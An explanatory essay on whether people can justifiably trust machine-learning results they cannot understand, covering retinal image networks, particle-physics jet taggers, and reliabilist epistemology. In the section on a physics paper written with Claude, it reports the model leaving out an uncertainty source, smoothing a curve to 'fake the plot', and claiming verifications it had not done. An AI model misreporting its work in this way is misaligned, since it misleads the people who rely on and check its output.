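# Trusting machine results that people cannot understand

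## What it means to understand a result, and what it means to trust one

Machine-learning systems are computer programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Scientists, doctors and mathematicians use them to find patterns, make forecasts and diagnoses, and write proofs. Some of the results turn out to be right even though nobody can explain them. Since the 2000s, philosophers of science have argued over what people are entitled to believe from such results, first in computer simulations and later in machine learning.

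A well-studied example comes from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors have been looking at retinas since the mid-1800s without learning to tell a man's from a woman's. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained neural networks (mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers) on photographs from 284,335 patients. They were mostly after risk factors for heart disease, but they included the patient's sex among the things to predict. They then tried the networks on patients whose photographs had played no part in the training: 12,026 from a British research database and 999 from an American eye-screening service. In both groups the networks scored 0.97 on a measure called the area under the curve, or AUC. Given one man's photograph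 and one woman's, picked at random, the networks would rank the pair correctly about 97 times in 100, where tossing a coin gives 50. (An AUC of 0.97 does not mean 97% accuracy on single photographs, though people sometimes report it that way.)

Nobody could say which features of the photographs the networks were using, and even now the explanation is only partial. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), trained their own network, studied pictures showing which image regions influenced its output, and drew up 14 hypotheses about how male and female retinas might differ. Five held up in two rounds of testing on new photographs. For example, male retinas have, on average, a longer and more branched network of blood vessels and a darker area around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The group then taught these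 differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no expertise. According to Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), both groups scored about 50% before the lesson, which is no better than chance, and about 66% after it. The networks still do far better than that.

When a network guesses a patient's sex from a photograph, the result matters little because the patient's sex is already in their record. But the same kind of network can output a diagnosis or a forecast that nobody can look up. Must someone understand why such a result is correct before accepting it, or is it enough to know that the method is usually right?

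### High-dimensional results

Part of the difficulty is the number of combinations. Suppose a disease depends on 20 yes-or-no facts about a patient, such as whether the patient smokes and whether they carry a certain gene. A researcher who takes the facts one at a time has 20 effects to examine. If facts can also matter in pairs, there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs to examine, and if they can matter in threes, there are 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 triples. All 20 facts together can describe 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different patients. A table with one line for each would take about twelve days to read nonstop at a line a second.

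Studying variables one at a time can miss their effect entirely. Suppose two genes, A and B, are each switched on in half the population, independently of each other, and a disease strikes exactly those people who have one gene on and the other off. Half the people with A on have the disease, and so do half the people with A off. The same is true of B, so each gene looks irrelevant on its own even though the two together determine who has the disease. This can happen with any number of genes. If the disease strikes whenever an odd number of 20 such genes are on, a researcher who knows the state of 19 of them in a patient can still predict the disease no better than a coin toss.

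A result is high-dimensional when it depends on many variables acting together in this way, so that no short list of separate effects reproduces it. A supermarket bill may depend on sixty prices, but it is not high-dimensional in this sense, because each price adds its own amount whatever the others are. Some high-dimensional results are still easy to understand because they follow a simple rule, such as "an odd number of them hold". They are hard to understand when nobody can find a compact rule for how the variables combine.

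Photographs have far more than 20 variables. The network in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) takes in pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so each picture has 150,528 variables and more than 11 billion pairs of variables.

We don't yet know whether the difference between male and female retinas is high-dimensional in the strict sense, but the available evidence leans that way. An earlier version of the Vancouver study, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023), found that each of the five differences was small, between roughly 0.2 and 0.3 of the ordinary spread among people. If the measurements follow bell curves, a difference of 0.3 alone lets someone guess the sex correctly about 56%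 of the time. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) reports that a formula using 42 measurements chosen by people reached 80.4% accuracy in patients over 40, and it describes the features behind the networks' better results as "elusive".

The missing part might be a handful of features that nobody has yet thought to measure. Ipek Oruç, who led the Vancouver work, expects further differences to turn up. Or it might be many faint traces that count only in combination, which is closer to what Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) suspect in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. They think specialists may never get an answer in terms of features they can see, because no person can match a network at combining tiny variations across billions of pixels. The five verified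 differences also came from a fairly weak network, with an AUC of 0.73 after training on 3,306 images. Poplin's networks, which were trained on about 1.8 million, may use quite different information.

### Prediction, knowledge and understanding

A prediction is a statement about a case whose answer the person making it does not yet have. It can come true by luck. Someone who picks the winning horse by sticking a pin in the race card has predicted the winner without knowing which horse would win. Knowledge requires at least a true belief held on good grounds. A sailor with a printed tide table, for example, knows that high water comes at 4.12 this afternoon.

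A sailor who relies on a tide table may have no idea why it is right. Understanding a result means grasping why it holds, and a person shows it by explaining the result, applying it to new cases and saying when it would fail. Someone who understands tides can explain that the moon and sun raise them, can roughly work out the tides on a differently shaped coast, and will distrust the table when a storm is pushing the sea inland. A person can also understand something without being able to predict it. A physicist understands why a thrown die tumbles and stops as it does, but can't predict which number will come up.

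An ophthalmologist can use a network's output on a retinal photograph to predict the patient's sex. Given the network's test results, the ophthalmologist arguably knows the patient's sex, but still does not understand the result.

The most practically important part of understanding a result is being able to say when it would fail. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) describes networks that predict a patient's recorded race from X-rays and other scans, though experts know of no obvious sign of race in such images. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) tested similar predictions on ultrasound videos of the heart. Race predictions were less accurate and carried over poorly from one institution to another, while predictions of age and sex carried over well. The experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from other traits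 that happened to differ between the racial groups in the data. This does not show that the X-ray networks do the same. Still, someone who knew how the ultrasound networks predicted race could have foreseen trouble at the next hospital, which no one could have done from the first hospital's accuracy figures alone.

There are also different things to understand: how the network gets from the photograph to its output, what differs between male and female eyes, and why they differ. The Vancouver group made progress on what differs. There is little beyond conjecture about the cause. Yamashita's group found that sex became easier to predict from retinal measurements between the ages of eight and eleven, and suggests that sex hormones may play a part.

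### Opacity

In 2009, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys defined the terms usually used for processes that people cannot follow. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) examines each part of his definitions. Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time, meaning the steps that matter to whether the output is right. The process is essentially opaque to a person, X, if knowing them all is "impossible, given the nature of X".

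Ordinary opacity depends on who is looking, and when. A tax calculation that is clear to an accountant can be opaque to the taxpayer until he has spent a few days studying it. Essential opacity does not go away with study. Durán and Formanek take "impossible" here to mean impossible within the limits of human time, space and mental capacity. They point out that it cannot mean logically impossible, since the idea of a person reading through a trillion steps contains no contradiction. They also distinguish access to the steps from the ability to check them. A program could give its user complete access by printing every operation it performs, and the user would still be unable to work through the printout.

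Some of the reasons people cannot follow computer systems have nothing to do with those limits. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) repeats Burrell's (2016) list of sources of opacity: companies and states keep systems secret, users lack the technical training to read them, and the computation is too large and complex. The paper's example of secrecy is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to follow, but outsiders cannot see inside because a company owns it. A court order would end the secrecy, and a course of study would provide the missing training, but neither would help with the size and complexity of the computation. The dispute over machine results is about this last source of opacity.

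Humphreys thought that the size of a computation mattered only because computers are fast. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* quotes him as imagining a computation slowed down until a person could examine every step, which would make it transparent. Since slowing it down is impractical, Humphreys concluded that people must stop insisting on transparency in computational science. The thought experiment suits the simulations he had in mind much better than it suits neural networks. In a weather simulation, each step stands for something, such as air moving from one place to the next, so a patient reader could say what had happened.

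### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its input is a set of numbers, which in the retinal case are the brightness and colour of each pixel. The network multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative totals with zero, and passes the results to the next layer, which does similar arithmetic. The last layer produces a number that people read as, say, the probability that the patient is male.

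Nobody chooses the weights. In the procedure Poplin's group describe, the weights start out random. The training program runs a photograph through the network, compares the output with the patient's recorded sex, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with photograph after photograph. Each of the group's networks had 22 million weights, and they averaged the outputs of ten networks. Reading out one network's weights at one per second would take more than eight months.

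Even for someone with the eight months, the numbers would not explain the output. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, notes that every weight in a network is open to inspection and that the mathematics is perfectly exact, and yet the whole remains "semantically unintelligible": people cannot translate it into statements about the thing it describes. He contrasts this with a linear model, which has the form

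y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ.

If y is the rent of a flat and x₁ its floor area, then b₁ is what each extra square metre adds to the rent. A reader can say what each term contributes.

The disease with two genes shows how a network differs. Let a = 1 if gene A is on and 0 if it is off, and define b likewise for gene B. A small network with two intermediate units can classify every patient correctly. One unit computes a + b. The other computes a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The output is the first unit's value minus twice the second's, which is 1 when exactly one gene is on and 0 otherwise. No single number in this network is the effect of gene A. The gene enters both units with a weight of 1, and switching it on raises the output if B is off and lowers it if B is on. A reader can work this out in a minute for two genes, but nobody knows how to do it by inspection for 22 million weights,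 most of which act on the outputs of earlier layers and correspond to nothing that doctors have a name for.

### Reliability, reliance and trust

Reliability is a method's tendency to give correct outputs in a stated range of conditions. Korot's group built a network to identify a person's sex from retinal photographs. It was right 86.5% of the time on photographs from the same database as its training examples, and 78.6% of the time on photographs from a London eye hospital. Among the hospital photographs, it was right 85.4% of the time when the centre of the retina was healthy and 69.4% when it was diseased. The network's reliability therefore can't be stated without specifying whose eyes were photographed. Durán and Formanek base their theory of justified belief, computational reliabilism, on reliability.

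To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work, as people do with a bridge or a thermometer. People can rely on an unreliable method or refuse to rely on a sound one. Suppose a clinic used Korot's network to catch photographs filed under the wrong patient, by flagging each one where the predicted sex disagreed with the record. The clinic would be relying on the network to find misfiled photographs, whatever its staff thought about how the network works.

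Trust, in a modest sense, means accepting an output without checking it oneself. A clerk at that clinic who moves the photograph on the network's output alone trusts the network, while one who pulls the file after every alarm relies on it without trusting it. Doboszewski and Elder observe that this kind of trust does not require an explanation of the mechanism, and that philosophers have long said the same about scientific instruments such as microscopes. On some accounts, trust also requires that the trusted party can be answerable to the person who trusts, as a colleague can be but a microscope cannot.

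### The views in dispute

Some physicists and philosophers expect machine results to outgrow human understanding, and think people should stop demanding explanations and work out when a system deserves trust. Computational reliabilists argue that a good enough record, established in the right way, justifies belief even if no one can follow the process. Their opponents hold that nothing can replace understanding, either in science or in decisions that people have to defend to one another. Other philosophers accept that machines can be reliable but deny that anyone can trust them the way people trust each other. Some researchers, including the Vancouver group, expect to turn what machines have found into something people can learn, so they doubt that people must choose between understanding a result and trusting it.

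## The view that machine results will outgrow human understanding

Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, thinks people should get used to not understanding what machines find. He raised the idea at the end of a review article, *Modern Machine Learning and Particle Physics* (2021), and argued for it in an essay, *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022). His main example comes from his own field, particle physics.

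### Finding top quarks

The Large Hadron Collider smashes protons together and records the particles that come out. Some collisions produce a top quark, the heaviest known quark, which decays long before it can reach a detector. It nearly always decays into a bottom quark and a W boson, and about two times in three the W boson decays into two more quarks. Each of the three quarks then becomes a spray of particles. If the top quark was moving fast, the sprays overlap, and the detector records a single narrow bundle called a jet. Lighter quarks and gluons (the particles that bind quarks together) also make jets, and these can outnumber the top jets by 10,000 to one.

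In 2008 Schwartz and three colleagues published a method for picking out top jets. It relies on physicists' knowledge that a top jet should have the mass of a top quark and should usually contain three smaller jets, one for each of the final quarks. Schwartz recalls that before this, people did not hope to find top quarks at such high energies. The neural networks that now outperform such methods do not need to be given this knowledge. A typical one takes in the momentum of every particle in the jet, up to 600 numbers, and learns from labelled examples.

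Kasieczka, Plehn and colleagues (2019), in *The Machine Learning Landscape of Top Taggers*, compared more than a dozen programs on the same 2 million simulated jets, half of them top jets. They set each program to keep 30% of the top jets and counted how many of the other jets it wrongly kept. The best single network, ParticleNet, wrongly kept about one in 1,300.

Physicists often combine the two figures by dividing the share of top jets kept by the square root of the share of other jets let through. This score is roughly how much more clearly a signal will stand out from chance fluctuations. ParticleNet scores 0.3 × √1,300, or about 11. In slides for the talk *Theoretical High-Energy Physics and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Schwartz gives scores of 2.6 for the best method of 2008 and 3.4 for the best of 2014.

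All these jets were simulated. Schwartz admits in his review that nobody designed the simulations to get every faint correlation right, so some of the patterns the networks use may not exist in nature. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Top Taggers from JetClass to a Full-Simulation Z′ → tt̄ Search* (2026) applied several trained networks to a fuller simulation of one of the collider's detectors. Their ranking mostly held, which is reassuring, although this test also relied on simulation.

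### From jets to superhuman minds

In 2021 Schwartz said the networks were ahead because they find many more differences between the two kinds of jet than physicists had thought of. He left open whether anyone could state those differences simply. Attempts to interpret the networks had mostly turned up things physicists already knew. A physicist could show, for example, that a network's output contained all the useful information in a familiar variable such as mass. This explains why the network does as well as that variable, but not why it does better.

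He saw three ways this could end. Physicists might have missed something ordinary, in which case they will find it and interpret the networks along familiar lines. Or the understanding they want might lie beyond human intelligence. Quantum field theory takes about 20 years to learn, and the next theory might take 100 years or 1,000. He thought the most promising outcome was that people would build a new language for what machines find. He compared this to getting to know the logarithm, which means little to people until they have met it as a graph, an infinite series and the inverse of the exponential, and have started to see it everywhere.

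By 2022 Schwartz had become more pessimistic. People can extract a few simple variables from a network, he writes, but "the machine always does better than these observables alone". That advantage is the reason for using a network, and he expects it to grow. As for a new language, he now says that people can only reduce what the machine understands to their own language, because they can't process the machine's directly.

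Schwartz supports this forecast by comparing the sizes of brains and language models. A honeybee's brain has about a billion synapses (the connections between nerve cells), a cat's about 10 trillion and a person's about 100 trillion. PaLM, a language model that Google announced in 2022, had 540 billion parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights), while similar models a few years earlier had 100 million. Schwartz concludes that models grow about tenfold a year, whereas our ancestors' brains took 10 million years to triple in size. He expected language models to match people within a few years and surpass them by the end of the decade. He says nobody expects to teach calculus to a cat, and asks why we should expect machines to be able to explain things to us. He therefore rejects the proposal by Mario Krenn and colleagues that a machine that understands something should be able to pass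 that understanding on to a person.

Schwartz doesn't think this would be a disaster. In the 2024 slides he says that he doesn't understand the proof of Fermat's last theorem but is glad that somebody does, and he asks whether that somebody has to be human. It's a fair question, since most of what anyone believes about science rests on other people's understanding. But the specialists who follow that proof can check one another, and a result that no person follows lacks that safeguard.

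The comparison of sizes is the weakest part of the argument. Anna Golubeva, a researcher at the same AI institute as Schwartz, replied within weeks in *On interpretability in AI* (2022). She doubts that a parameter does the same job as a synapse, and mentions work suggesting that a single synapse is more like a small network. She adds that a model's abilities also depend on the amount, quality and presentation of its training data, so they can't be inferred from its size alone.

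Machines may well overtake people, but counting parameters has not been a good way to tell when, as Schwartz's own dates also show. At tenfold growth a year, PaLM's successors would have passed 100 trillion parameters in 2024 or 2025. His 2024 slides match this projection, giving OpenAI's GPT-4 170 trillion parameters without a source and declaring machine and biological intelligence comparable "now". Yet *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports that in March 2026 he told a meeting of physicists that language models would surpass human intelligence in five years, still using parameters as the measure. A larger mind also wouldn't necessarily have thoughts that a smaller one couldn't follow.

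### Whether the machine always does better

Schwartz's claim about simple variables had already failed for one kind of jet when he made it. In *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2020) studied jets from W bosons, where a network slightly but consistently outperformed six standard variables. They looked for pairs of jets that the network and the six variables ranked in opposite orders. Then they searched a large family of formulas, each describing how energy is spread within a jet, for the one that most often agreed with the network on those pairs. Adding that formula as a seventh variable closed the gap. The formula had a physical interpretation, and physicists had overlooked it.

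Top jets have been harder. In *Feature Selection with Distance Correlation*, Das, Kasieczka and Shih (2022) searched 7,320 formulas of the same general kind and chose nine, which they added to three basic quantities: the jet's mass, its momentum and the mass of the part most likely to be a W boson. When set to keep 30% of top jets, their program let through one in 1,249 other jets, roughly matching ParticleNet's score from the 2019 comparison. By then, however, newer networks had done better. LorentzNet let through one in 2,195, and PELICAN one in 2,289.

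Measured by AUC the difference looks trivial, 0.982 for the twelve variables against 0.987 for PELICAN. But suppose there are 10,000 other jets for every top jet. The twelve variables would then leave a physicist with about 27 unwanted jets for each top jet kept, and PELICAN would leave about 15. The 2026 benchmarking study likewise found that networks with similar AUCs could differ by a factor of 3.3 in how clearly they made a signal stand out, at a setting that throws away 99.9% of the background. So Schwartz is right that a small margin can matter a great deal. (The twelve-variable program isn't entirely readable either. People can say what each variable measures, but a small network with about 1,400 parameters decides how to combine them.)

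The physicist Andrew Larkoski has worked out by hand much of what distinguishes top jets, and his work gives some idea of where such results stop being easy for people to understand. In *Systematic Interpretability and the Likelihood for Boosted Top Quark Identification* (2024), he starts from a few requirements, such as three hard prongs of energy with the right masses, and derives the best possible test for telling top jets from bottom-quark jets, up to a certain level of approximation. The prongs provide most of the discrimination. To imitate them, a light quark or gluon has to emit two energetic particles at wide angles. Each emission lowers the probability by a factor of about ten, so only around one ordinary jet in 100 manages it. Physicists can add further clues, including the pattern of radiation between the two quarks from the W boson. But in *More QCD Masterclass Lectures on Jet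 Physics and Machine Learning*, Larkoski (2026) concedes that the possibilities eventually become too unwieldy to pack into a variable "that a human can easily understand". His concession is somewhat more persuasive because he opens the same lectures by defending physics as something people do for their own understanding.

The gap between machine results and human understanding need not keep growing. If someone knew exactly how probable each possible jet was for a top quark and for everything else, the ratio of the two probabilities would sort jets as well as any method can, including a network of any size. Papers disagree about how close today's networks come to this limit. *The Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging* (2024) used artificial jets with known probabilities and reported that the best networks fell well short, by a factor of roughly ten in Larkoski's summary. *SURFing to the Fundamental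 Limit of Jet Tagging* (2025) used a different method of generating jets and put the best networks within a factor of two of the limit. Koller and Reyes-González (2026), in *The fundamental limit of jet tagging*, returned to the earlier approach and found a much smaller shortfall for jets from W, Z and Higgs bosons than for top jets. If the networks are already near the limit, physicists' own variables can catch up, as they did with W bosons.

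### What would put a result out of reach

Schwartz's essay conflates three reasons why a person might fail to understand a machine's result: it might have too many steps to read, it might have no description short enough to be useful, or it might depend on concepts that people don't have and can't acquire. These reasons need different evidence, and the top-quark example supports only some of them.

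PELICAN, which identifies top jets, has only about 45,000 parameters, few enough to read aloud in a day, so length isn't the main obstacle to understanding it. As with the retinal networks, reading the numbers wouldn't explain how it works. When a result is hard to understand because it is long, people can divide the reading among themselves, or summarise each part and reason from the summaries. This works when each part means something on its own, as the lemmas in a long proof do, but it doesn't help with a list of network weights.

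The lack of a short description is more serious, and counting shows that it could happen. In the earlier example of a disease that depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, a rule for who has the disease must give a yes or a no for every possible patient, so writing it out as a table takes 1,048,576 binary digits. Some rules, like the one about odd numbers, have much shorter descriptions, but most do not, because there are far fewer short strings of digits than possible rules. In any given code, fewer than one possible rule in 500 has a description at least ten digits shorter than the full table.

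Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, use a related count to argue that language models might make internal distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They show that if a model's internal states are treated as infinite in number, there are more possible distinctions among them than finite descriptions. They grant that most of these distinctions would be noise, and they leave open whether trained models use any that people can't put into words. The count alone can't settle this, because the rules of nature aren't a random sample of possible rules, and many of those physicists have found are short. A machine needs a finite description as much as a person does. PELICAN's 45,000 numbers describe how top jets differ from others, but no person can use a description of that length and kind.

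Schwartz says that people can hold five to nine concepts in working memory, but the number seems to be lower when the variables interact. Halford, Baker and colleagues tested this in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005). They showed people graphs of made-up data in which the effect of one variable depended on the values of others, and asked them to complete sentences describing the pattern. An easy item might involve a fertiliser whose effect depends on the soil, and a harder one a fertiliser whose effect depends on the soil, the rainfall and the season together. The researchers chose this task because nobody can do it by taking the variables one at a time. The problems had two to five interacting variables. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three variables and four, and with five variables people did no better than chance. The researchers concluded that the limit is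 about four.

This is a limit on what people can take in at once, without help. They get round it by combining many things into one. The rule about an odd number of genes is a 20-way interaction, far beyond anything in the experiment, but a ten-year-old can apply it once someone states it. Schwartz himself describes good notation and symmetry as tools of this kind. Given the experiment, anyone is very unlikely to spot a 20-way pattern by staring at the data, but people might still understand the pattern if someone found the right way to express it. It is still unclear whether there is such a way for top jets.

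### Whether some truths are closed to people

Schwartz makes the boldest of these claims when he compares people to cats, which is that some concepts are beyond us altogether. He suggests that machines may appreciate ideas more powerful than symmetry, which "may never be understandable to human beings". The philosopher Colin McGinn defended a general version of this claim in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to understand the theory. Rats are closed to things that monkeys can grasp, and monkeys to things that we can. Human minds also evolved, with their own strengths and gaps, so it would be odd if they alone had no such limits. A truth that is closed to us need not be mysterious in itself. McGinn thought that the way the brain produces consciousness was probably such a truth, and that it had a natural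 explanation that people would never grasp.

The physicist David Deutsch rejects this view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He thinks people differ from other animals in kind. A simple computer can run any program that a better computer can, if it has enough time and memory, and Deutsch holds that people are universal in a similar way, because they can understand anything that can be explained. If an explanation is too long or too slow for an unaided brain, people can use paper, computers and perhaps improved brains to follow it. A cat isn't universal, so it couldn't learn chess even with more time. Deutsch also thinks that belief in a realm beyond explanation is no better than belief in the supernatural, since anyone could use it to excuse any failure to explain something.

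The argument from computers is not enough to establish Deutsch's conclusion. A person could carry out every multiplication in PELICAN with pencil and paper and arrive at its answer for a given jet without understanding the result. The conclusion also requires that people can form any concept an explanation calls for, which McGinn doubts. But McGinn can't produce an example, because we can't state a concept we are unable to form, and a problem that has defeated everyone so far may just be hard. Pierucci's group suggest that evidence could come from a pattern inside a model that researchers can locate reliably and alter with predictable effects, while every attempt to say what it represents fails. Even this might only show that the researchers hadn't yet thought of the right concept.

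Much of the question about machine results doesn't depend on who is right. Deutsch's claim covers only things that can be explained. If the last part of PELICAN's advantage comes from thousands of faint correlations that no principle ties together, there may be nothing to explain beyond the correlations themselves. Deutsch could then be right about human minds while top jets stay as puzzling as they are now. Schwartz's view doesn't depend on McGinn's either. A theory that took 1,000 years to learn would be one that humans could understand, in Deutsch's sense, but it would be no use to anyone now alive. The top-quark evidence fits this more modest view quite well, since there is no sign in it of a concept that physicists are unable to form.

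### Golubeva's case for demanding understanding

Golubeva mainly objects that Schwartz writes about what AI might achieve in physics and ignores how people already use it. In her reply, she describes a network that learned to classify X-ray images from one laboratory but did badly on images from another. It had relied largely on markers that the first laboratory put at the edges of its images. Even after researchers corrected this, the network's performance varied with the size and resolution of the image, the machine that took it, and the patient's age and ethnicity. She argues that users who don't know what a model depends on must either use it only where they can check its answers against known ones or take a risk that science shouldn't accept.

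This is a good reason to want understanding, but not to expect it. She expects it because people make these systems. She argues that AI is a tool, not an organism evolving on its own, so it is up to us to engineer machines that can explain themselves if we want them. Some researchers are trying. But people choose only a network's general form and training procedure, not its weights. Similarly, breeders have produced fast racehorses for centuries without understanding much about the genetics of speed.

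Schwartz had also acknowledged the danger of brittle models, warning in 2021 that methods trained on ordinary events could misclassify rare accidents, such as a cosmic ray arriving just as a particle decays, as a new particle. Some of Golubeva's other evidence is now out of date. She wrote that language models were far from producing a coherent scientific paper, but three years later Schwartz got one to write such a paper.

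### A physics paper by Claude

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Schwartz tested whether Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, could do theoretical physics research under his direction. Anthropic published his account in March 2026. He limited himself to typed instructions and did not edit files or paste in his own calculations. The problem concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the debris when electrons and positrons collide. The usual approximations give nonsensical results at one kink in its distribution, and the aim was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz chose a problem of the sort he would give a second-year graduate student, and he was confident he could solve it himself.

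Within three days Claude had written a 20-page draft that looked professional, with graphs that matched what Schwartz expected. When he read it properly, he found that Claude had done what he calls faking the plot. He had asked for a graph with an uncertainty band that covered three sources of uncertainty. Such a band is the strip around a curve that shows how far off the prediction might be. Claude had left out one source because its effect seemed too large, and had then altered the curve to make it smoother.

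A worse error was at the start of the paper, in the central formula from which all the later results followed. Claude had taken the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. It looked so natural that Schwartz missed the error at first, and he spent hours confirming it was the source of the trouble. Claude then needed only a short instruction to derive the missing piece and redo the calculation.

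Schwartz also had OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini check Claude's work. The models caught some of each other's mistakes, and GPT solved an integral that Claude could not. Agreement among all three was usually a good sign, but in a few places he found that all three had missed terms. Claude also often reported that it had verified something when it hadn't, and Schwartz had to tell it which of the field's standard tests to apply. It could then finish a test in about five minutes, where a student might take two weeks.

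After more than 110 drafts, the paper was correct as far as Schwartz could tell. He estimates that it would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. But he found his own expertise "essential" for judging whether the work was right. He rated the language models of the time as equal to a second-year graduate student, and guessed that they would reach the level of a PhD graduate or postdoctoral researcher around March 2027.

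This is one physicist's account of one project, and the outcome might have been different with another problem, a less expert supervisor or different instructions. Still, it is hard to reconcile with Schwartz's 2022 essay. The signs of quality visible to a non-specialist, such as confident text, tidy graphs and the agreement of three models, each appeared at some point while the physics was wrong. Schwartz found the errors because he understood the subject. At least with systems of this middling level, a person who accepted the output without that understanding would have accepted a false result.

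Schwartz's experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 is much weaker evidence about stronger systems. Some have appeared since. Larkoski mentions that during his 2026 summer school OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the flow of fluids. Better systems may make fewer mistakes, or they may make mistakes that are harder to find, and the experiment doesn't show which. Schwartz also could have solved the problem he gave Claude without its help. He says he can't wait to read papers that go beyond his "cognitive horizon", but he would not be able to check those the way he checked Claude's, so he would need some other reason to believe them.

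## The view that reliability is enough to justify belief

One reason to believe a result that nobody can follow is that the method behind it is usually right. People already believe many ordinary things on this basis. A woman who hears her brother's voice on the phone knows at once who is calling, though she couldn't say which features of the sound she recognised. She is nearly always right, so it would be odd to say she has no grounds for her belief. If she had decided it was her brother before she picked up, because she hoped he would ring, she could have been right only by luck.

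The American philosopher Alvin Goldman developed this view into a theory, process reliabilism, in 1979. According to the theory, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones, so it doesn't have to be infallible. In a passage that Durán and Formanek quote, Goldman compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by accident, but someone who gets a good cup from a good machine can expect another tomorrow.

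The theory suits opaque computers because it requires little of the believer. The woman doesn't have to explain how she recognises voices, or even know that she is good at it. Her belief is justified because a reliable process produced it.

### Why inspecting the steps is no help

In 2018 Durán and Formanek adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations and called their version computational reliabilism. They treat the relevant steps of an opaque computation as steps in an argument for its result. Nobody can check all of these steps, so if inspection were the only way to justify a result, scientists would have no right to believe their own simulations. Durán and Formanek think scientists do have this right, so they look for a justification that doesn't depend on inspecting every step.

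The problem has been compared to one in mathematics. Nobody can check a statement about all whole numbers one number at a time, so mathematicians use indirect methods such as induction, in which they prove the statement for the first number and then show that if it holds for any number, it holds for the next. These methods need their own justification, and so does whatever replaces inspection of machine results.

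Julian Newman thinks opacity is a symptom of poor software engineering, since good programmers build a system from modules, which makes errors easier to find and correct. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because programmers deliberately hide the workings of one level of a system from people who work on another. Newman's remedy may work well for simulations that people write module by module, but it helps less with a neural network, whose weights no programmer designed.

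Another remedy is to have a second program explain the first. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma consider a program that classifies skin cancers and a second program that reports how the first used the size, shape and colour of a mole. A doctor would need a reason to believe the report, and the second program may be as hard to inspect as the first. They conclude that such tools only move the problem to the second program. This is too sweeping, since some tools produce a short decision tree that anyone can read. But the doctor would still have to check whether the tree matches the first program, probably by comparing their outputs on many moles. That comparison is a test of reliability, so a reliabilist can fairly cite it as support for their view.

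### Four sources of reliability

Durán and Formanek replace inspection with evidence from outside the computation. They name four sources of such evidence for simulations, and say that much of their account extends to other uses of computers. An example Durán often uses shows how the sources apply to machine learning. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a team led by Peter Richardson used software from the company BenevolentAI to look for existing drugs that might help patients. Durán (2025) explains in *Beyond transparency* that the software gathers facts from research papers and medical databases into a knowledge graph, a web of links between diseases, genes and drugs, and then searches it. The team picked out baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis.

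One source is verification and validation. Verification means checking that a program correctly carries out the intended mathematics, and validation means checking its output against the world. For BenevolentAI's software, verification would include checking that the search finds links that are in the graph and doesn't invent others. Validation came from laboratory tests and from patients. Durán reports that baricitinib proved highly effective against the symptoms of COVID-19. But this validates only one suggestion. To estimate the software's reliability, we would need to know how many of its other suggestions turned out well, which Durán doesn't discuss.

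In robustness analysis, researchers build several different models and see which results they share. Durán and Formanek describe a comparison of two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts in realistic detail. The other divided the population into cells, each assigned to its nearest airport, and assumed that people within a cell mix evenly. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second had 5 to 10% more people infected, because of its simpler assumption about mixing. The closer agreement on timing gave the researchers more reason to believe that result than the number of people infected.

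Researchers could test the baricitinib result in the same way by building the graph from different papers, or changing the search method, and checking whether the drug still came out near the top. Agreement is weaker evidence when the models may share a mistake, as when three language models all missed the same terms in Schwartz's calculation.

The history of a technique also counts, including its failures. BenevolentAI's software uses best-first search, which follows the most promising link first. Durán says this has worked very well for finding drugs in the graph. His example of a failure is Therac-25, a radiation treatment machine that gave patients overdoses because of software errors its makers hadn't properly tested for. Its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to stop an overdose. Competent programmers now avoid these mistakes. A technique with a good record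 in one field may still do badly in another, and how far any record supports the next result is partly a statistical question.

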